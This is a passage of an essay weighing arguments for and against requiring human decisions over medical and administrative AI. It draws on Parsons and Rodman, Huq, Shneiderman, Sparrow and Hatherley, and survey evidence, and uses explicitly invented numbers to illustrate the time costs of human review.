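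Defenders have also changed their minds about diagnosis. In *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, the philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) could still describe it as a role that people traditionally thought central to being a doctor. By October 2026, according to UVA Research News, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accepted that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. They saw the doctor's lasting role in the treatment decisions that follow.

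People should give up claims that the evidence no longer supports, so defenders of human-centred design can reasonably change their position. They are at fault if they demanded a human decision for the sake of accuracy and still demand it after the machine has become more accurate. Those who always cared about accountability have not changed their position. One way to tell the two groups apart is to ask them in advance which result would change their minds. Supporters of automation could answer the same question.

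Muyskens and colleagues want to remove the radiologist from reading spinal scans. They complain that people apply the standard worries about medical AI "fetishistically", raising concerns about opacity, safety, bias, accountability and trust with every system, whether or not it has the problem. Their software measures the spinal canal, so the fear that AI will steer doctors towards the wrong treatment hardly applies to it.

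They are right that a worry needs a reason in each case. But a fixed list of questions is useful in the way a pilot's checklist is, because people skip checks they feel sure they don't need. One of the people judging which worries apply to the spinal software also helped to develop it.

### Motives and definitions

In *The AI Delusion*, Miah, who teaches science communication at the University of Salford, writes that the belief that people are irreplaceable may come from a psychological need. He points out that astronomy and evolutionary biology each took away a reason for thinking humans special. He suspects that people now insist on some core ability no machine can copy because the alternative is hard to face.

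Miah may be right about some people, but he gives no evidence about anyone's motives, and a motive wouldn't settle the question. A passenger who is afraid of flying can still be right that a particular aircraft is unsafe. People who sell automation have motives too. Miah also grants that caution about AI is often justified. His historical pattern is about what machines can do, so it doesn't address much of the defenders' case, which is about who should answer for what machines do.

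Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, criticises human-centred AI using the work of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that "the human", as an object of study, is a fairly recent invention. In the 20 texts Ryan examined, supporters of human-centred AI define themselves against "machine-centred" AI, an approach that nobody claims to follow, and companies can adopt the human-centred label without changing much. Ryan also warns that people have often defined the human in ways that excluded others.

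That warning affects both sides. Muyskens and colleagues would automate only tasks that aren't "importantly human", and somebody has to decide which those are.

His most practical point is that supporters of human-centred AI trace unfair results to human data, design and interpretation, and then prescribe more human control. These positions can be compatible, because the people who correct a bias can be different from the people who caused it. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, however, people mostly followed severely biased recommendations, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time is a poor remedy. An auditor who compares the results for thousands of applicants has a much better chance of catching the bias.

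Ryan's argument offers little support for automation. He doubts that AI brings steady progress, objects to the idea that nobody can opt out of it, and would like designers to consider other species too. *A plea for inhuman centred AI*, which draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, also criticises human-centred AI and calls for a fuller account of the human that includes vulnerability. On that view, human limits can matter. This is harder to defend for the limits of the person who decides than for those of the person who is ill, since a patient gains nothing from her surgeon's tiredness.

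### Someone who answers for the decision

Parsons and Rodman make the most careful case for the doctor. They argue that a diagnosis can be correct or incorrect, but the choice of treatment has no single correct answer because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, and many patients have several illnesses, little money or goals that no trial measured. Departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and UVA Research News quotes their conclusion that "someone must answer for that deviation".

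Parsons and Rodman add a condition that most human decision requirements fail. A clinician's responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor at an insurer who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim does not meet that condition, and neither does a doctor who lends her name to a prescription she never saw. If they are right, a rule that requires only a signature gives patients only the appearance of accountability.

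Their argument supports human decisions only in certain cases. It applies most clearly to choices like the one between an operation that might restore a patient's walking and a safer drug that leaves her in pain. A more accurate machine doesn't weaken the argument there, because the patient and doctor aren't trying to settle a question of accuracy. The argument doesn't cover measuring a spinal canal or reading a mammogram, where later events can show who was right.

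The time a doctor spends for each patient she helps depends on how often patients' circumstances change which treatment is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes treatment for 1,000 patients and that 100 of them need something different. A doctor who thinks about each case for ten minutes spends about 167 hours. If the software asks patients about their goals and sends her 300 cases that include 90 of the 100, she spends 50 hours. Reviewing the other 700 would take another 117 hours and find at most ten more patients, or about 12 hours for each. That might be worth it if the ten would otherwise have had major surgery they didn't want, but probably not if they would have taken a slightly inconvenient tablet.

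Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A company does have something to lose, but it mostly cares about its average record and doesn't expect to face the patient at the next appointment. But a personal stake can also make decisions worse. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may choose whatever is easiest to defend, which is often the textbook answer that Parsons and Rodman want her to be free to depart from.

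The professional bodies ask for less than this and give vaguer reasons. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. It says the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Doctors would share control at the system level, helping to define where human oversight remains essential and which work can pass to other staff, to patients or to technology.

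The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quality and efficiency of care. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the College thinks hospitals and clinics must govern AI locally because the US Food and Drug Administration still reviews few such devices. Psychiatric Times reports that the College wants this governance to cover a project's whole life, with stricter duties where the clinical risk is higher. The College also wants AI to support, never replace, a doctor's independent judgment.

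Neither body names a level of performance at which a doctor could step back. The American Medical Association's governing principle is that the physician's role will change but the profession's responsibilities won't, and no trial result could count against that. Critics have most reason to be suspicious of this part of the defence. Regulators should ask doctors where software fails, because they know a great deal about it, but doctors also earn their living from the work that would be automated. The College answers that doctors have a professional duty to put patients above self-interest, which requires the public to trust the people whose interest is at stake. A regulator could take doctors' evidence and leave the decision to people whose incomes don't depend on it.

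### The doctor's presence

In the 1930s the German critic Walter Benjamin asked what photography would do to painting. He thought an original work had an "aura", which came from its uniqueness and history, and that a copy lacked it. Lantos, in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors once had something similar, an authority that came from years of practice and from being in the room.

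Lantos, a paediatrician and bioethicist, doesn't think AI destroyed this. French physicians of the late 18th century had already begun to treat a patient's own account as an obstacle to seeing the disease. Anaesthesia let surgeons operate on people who couldn't speak. Hospitals organised care around machines and paperwork, and in 1927 the physician Francis Peabody complained in *JAMA* that a patient there soon "loses his personal identity". Guidelines and electronic records came later, and by the time AI arrived, doctors had long been learning to think in ways that suited it.

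This history supports part of the charge of romanticism, since the attentive doctor whom people want to protect from AI was often missing before AI arrived. It is also a reason to want such doctors back, because good care is still valuable even where past care was bad.

According to Lantos, software can now counsel a patient about the end of life and express concern, so the compassion a patient perceives no longer depends on a particular clinician. Some patients will be content with that, perhaps more than doctors expect. Others want someone who really does care whether they live, which is a reason to have a person present even if the software never makes a mistake. Being present takes staff time, but it doesn't require the person to decide anything. A nurse can sit with a frightened patient while software chooses the antibiotic.

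Sparrow and Hatherley offer the best argument for tying care to authority. If a patient comes to see her doctor as a "handmaiden" to the AI that chooses the treatment, she may find it hard to believe that the doctor is caring for her, even if the doctor cares about her.

Patients do accept care from people who don't make the decisions. When a family doctor passes on a pathologist's findings, few patients feel abandoned. Sparrow and Hatherley reply that we are used to doctors relying on other people but will find their reliance on AI more disturbing, particularly for diagnosis. That is a prediction about attitudes, and nobody yet knows whether it is right. If it is, it matters most in long illnesses such as addiction or depression, where trust in one person can be part of what makes the treatment work, and much less for a chest X-ray.

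### High automation and high control

Shneiderman replies that the charge rests on a false choice between people and machines. The review of his book in The New Atlantis quotes his claim that human-centred systems "emphasize human control, while embedding high levels of automation". One product he admires is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner sets a cleaning schedule for each room by phone and then leaves it alone.

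Shneiderman is right about this kind of control. The owner decides when and where the machine runs, without approving each turn around a chair leg. But high automation and high control don't go together when control means approving every case, because the person's speed then limits the machine's, however good the screen design is. His argument therefore can't support requiring a doctor's signature on every scan.

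His advice about cars shows how little he romanticises drivers. He wanted designers to help drivers with parking, lane-keeping and avoiding collisions instead of building cars that drive themselves. He expected drivers to need less control as the technology improved, with regional centres supervising traffic much as air-traffic controllers do. In emergencies, police and ambulance crews might take over nearby cars.

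The reviewer objects that this design now puts an official at the centre instead of the driver. That's a fair warning about system-level control in general, since someone always holds it. The reviewer also mocks Shneiderman's layers of safety culture, independent certification and government regulation, and doubts that more bureaucracy makes anyone feel empowered. It probably doesn't, but airline passengers benefit from these layers even though they have no control over the aircraft.

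Present evidence suggests that a city that had followed Shneiderman's advice to prefer assisted driving to self-driving would have had more people injured. Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven models, many of which brake automatically to avoid a collision. But nobody has run the exact comparison that would test this advice, between driverless cars and human drivers with the best possible assistance.

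### Skill and work worth doing

Another defence concerns the people who do the work. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) conclude from their analysis of 24,758 AI-related patents from the previous decade that inventors mostly aim to replace human tasks. The patents cluster on predictable work that people do alone, and few deal with work that people do together.

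Defenders of human-centred design give several reasons why companies build technology that replaces workers rather than helps them. Companies profit quickly from cutting labour costs, and the men who have filed most patents tend to prize efficiency. It is also harder to help a person than to replace one. And research on human-computer interaction seldom reaches industry. Patents cite 13.4% of the papers from its main conferences, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision.

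These figures are suggestive at best. A patent records what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it sells or what people use, and a good way of helping a team talk may be hard to patent. Constantinides and Quercia's healthcare examples also include an experiment in which an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving it to them didn't improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident and relied on it when it was unsure. The two researchers take this as a reason to train doctors and design better tools. That may well work, but until it does, patients might be better off with the machine's answer.

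In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Guest sorts technologies by their effect on human thinking. Guest uses "AI" for any relationship in which a device seems to take over some mental work, which can include using an abacus. An abacus enhances its user, who learns a new skill. A calculator replaces some effort for an adult who can already do arithmetic. Digital computers displaced the human "computers" who did calculations by hand for organisations such as NASA, and the skill declined. Guest calls enhancement beneficial, replacement neutral and displacement harmful.

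The category depends on who uses the device. A child who has a calculator before she can add never learns to add, so for her the calculator counts as displacement. That is why schools keep calculators away from young children, though accountants are free to use them.

This is a sensible way to think about skill, but it leaves out the people the work is for. A CT scanner has to solve an enormous number of equations to build each image, far more than a room full of human computers could solve while a patient waits. The machines that displaced those workers made brain scans possible. A full account would weigh the harm to workers who lost their skill against the benefit of the scan to the patient.

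Guest's distinction is most helpful for deciding who should practise. A trainee radiologist, like the child, needs to read scans before she sees the software's answer. A hospital can require this while she is learning, and use the software's answer to correct her mistakes afterwards so that they don't harm the patient. The College of Physicians worries most about trainees for the same reason. This doesn't require experienced doctors to approve every scan, and someone who values meaningful jobs should be wary of a rule that mainly has people clicking "approve" all day.

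Guest also wants people to notice the low-paid workers hidden behind machines, such as those who clean up data or correct a chatbot's answers. They are humans in the loop too, but most rules requiring a human decision do nothing for them. Better wages and conditions would help them more than a rule about who signs off on the result.

### A right to a human decision

Some defenders base their case on the person a decision affects. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* ranks automation among humanity's greatest achievements but expresses a growing unease about its place in daily life. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation addresses this concern by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely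 stay in the community, so a judge must stay involved.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four possible justifications for the right: that humans are more accurate, that the person affected should be able to take part and hear reasons, that a machine fails to consider her as an individual, and that automation harms society more widely. None persuaded him, and he proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. He had in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail, but not most trials.

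Huq argues that a machine may treat people with more dignity than a human reviewer would. In a passage that The Regulatory Review quotes, he describes a claimant who has to lay out her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her within minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer an impersonal system that doesn't judge her. People who use dating apps or sell a car online already choose to avoid human contact. Huq suspects that the demand for a human reviewer is "little more than an aesthetic preference".

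Huq is right that human treatment is often undignified, but he comes close to the romantic's mistake in reverse when he compares a hurried official with a machine that works. Solove and Matsumi make the same criticism of arguments that move too quickly from people's flaws to the conclusion that machines would improve matters. Huq's own example of Catherine Taylor, from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, supports their criticism. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, and the authorities refused her help with housing. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

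Taylor needed somebody who could listen and had the power to put things right, even if that person came in only after the machine. Huq says that claims to a right to a human decision are really about when people take part, since people always choose the data and design the system. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Right to a Human Decision*, though he writes from the side of those who want protection. He thinks the European right has failed at everything it was meant to do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and recommends involving people before, after and above the loop. Much of that is system-level control, with an appeal for the individual.

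Dignity can still be a reason to leave a decision to a person when a machine is better at it, but doing so can cause extra work and delay. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding the dangerous water pipes it was replacing. It went back to having people choose where to dig, with a far lower success rate. To use invented rates, if a tool is right at eight of every ten places where crews dig, and people are right at two, replacing 1,000 bad pipes takes 1,250 holes with the tool and 5,000 without it. Flint's choice caused the same kind of delay. Officials had wrongly told residents that their water was safe, so the residents' distrust made sense. Still, nobody's dignity required a person to choose where to dig, and residents could have inspected the tool's record instead.

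Letting people waive a right to a human decision causes much less delay than requiring one in every case. Suppose an office's staff decide 100 cases a week and have 1,000 waiting. If every case needs an official, the last claimant waits ten weeks. If 400 people accept a machine's decision, the other 600 get a human decision within six weeks, and the 400 hardly wait at all. Claimants can prefer a human for moral or aesthetic reasons without having to prove which. This works only if the office keeps enough staff on the human queue that long waits don't drive everyone to give up on it.

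### Where the saved time goes

Many supporters of medical AI promise that it will give doctors more time for their patients, a hope the cardiologist Eric Topol made famous in his book *Deep Medicine* (2019). Sparrow and Hatherley think this hope is naive. They expect for-profit clinics to use any saved time to see more patients, and public hospitals to do the same because costs are rising and many people lack care. Managers can also measure patients seen per hour much more easily than kindness.

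A doctor who sees patients for six hours a day at 20 minutes each sees 18 patients. If AI saves her five minutes of typing per visit, the clinic can keep 18 patients and give them 90 more minutes of conversation in total. Or it can shorten visits to 15 minutes and see 24 patients, who each get as much conversation as before. Sparrow and Hatherley predict that clinics will see more patients. That isn't obviously worse, since six people who would have waited now see a doctor, but patients don't get the extra conversation Topol promised.

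Their argument doesn't support the defenders either. A doctor checking the AI's work has to look at the screen, and the more she has to check, the less attention she has for her patient. If she accepts its answers without checking, they think patients will trust her less. A rule requiring doctors to review every output could therefore damage the care it is meant to protect.

Their essay predates chatbots, and part of it is out of date. They doubted that software would soon understand a real conversation between doctor and patient, with its accents and body language. AI scribes now draft notes from such conversations, and the College of Physicians accepts that they show promise in reducing paperwork. The economic argument holds up better. In Wang and colleagues' review of clinicians working with language models, total time spent didn't change.

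Sparrow and Hatherley conclude that anyone who wants more care should campaign for it directly, without waiting for AI. Topol also hoped that doctors would organise to protect the time AI saved, but Sparrow and Hatherley point out that American doctors failed to stop badly designed electronic records, and that AI may leave the profession weaker and more divided. A health service that wanted longer conversations could put them in its contracts and pay for them, whether or not a doctor still reads every scan.

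### What patients and doctors say

Psychiatric Times reports that the College of Physicians cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. Defenders of the human check tend to quote figures like this as support, but the question was about a doctor who uses AI, which is the arrangement the College recommends. Taken at face value, the answer is evidence against doctors using AI as well as against AI alone. Huq mentions a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Virtual care often means a human doctor on a screen, so that result is weak evidence of how patients feel about machines.

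People who have tried an automated service often like it better than these surveys suggest. Most of the young people with diabetes who had the AI eye test would probably choose it again, and most job applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer. Yet job seekers who compared hiring systems on paper cared most about having a human make the final decision. These results don't conflict, because people may be happy for a machine to examine or interview them and still want a person to decide, particularly when the decision could go against them.

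Doctors are much more united. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99% wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight, and 92% saw its greatest value in reducing administrative work. The article doesn't give the number of respondents.

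Even a very large survey of this kind would tell us little about patients' interests. Few people vote to give up their authority, so doctors would probably answer the same way whether their oversight saved lives or led to deaths. Their view is better evidence about what hospitals can introduce without resistance. John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, responded to the *JAMA* essay by saying that medicine also needs human judgment and intuition. Meehl and his successors tested those abilities against statistical prediction, and intuition seldom did better.

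Doctors use AI a little differently from how they talk about it. In a March survey by the Association, also reported by EMARKETER, 30% of the doctors who use AI had it create treatment plans, while 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Some of those plans may be just paperwork that the doctor has already thought through. Apart from those, doctors are handing over treatment planning, which Parsons and Rodman want them to keep, more than diagnosis, which the two are ready to give up.
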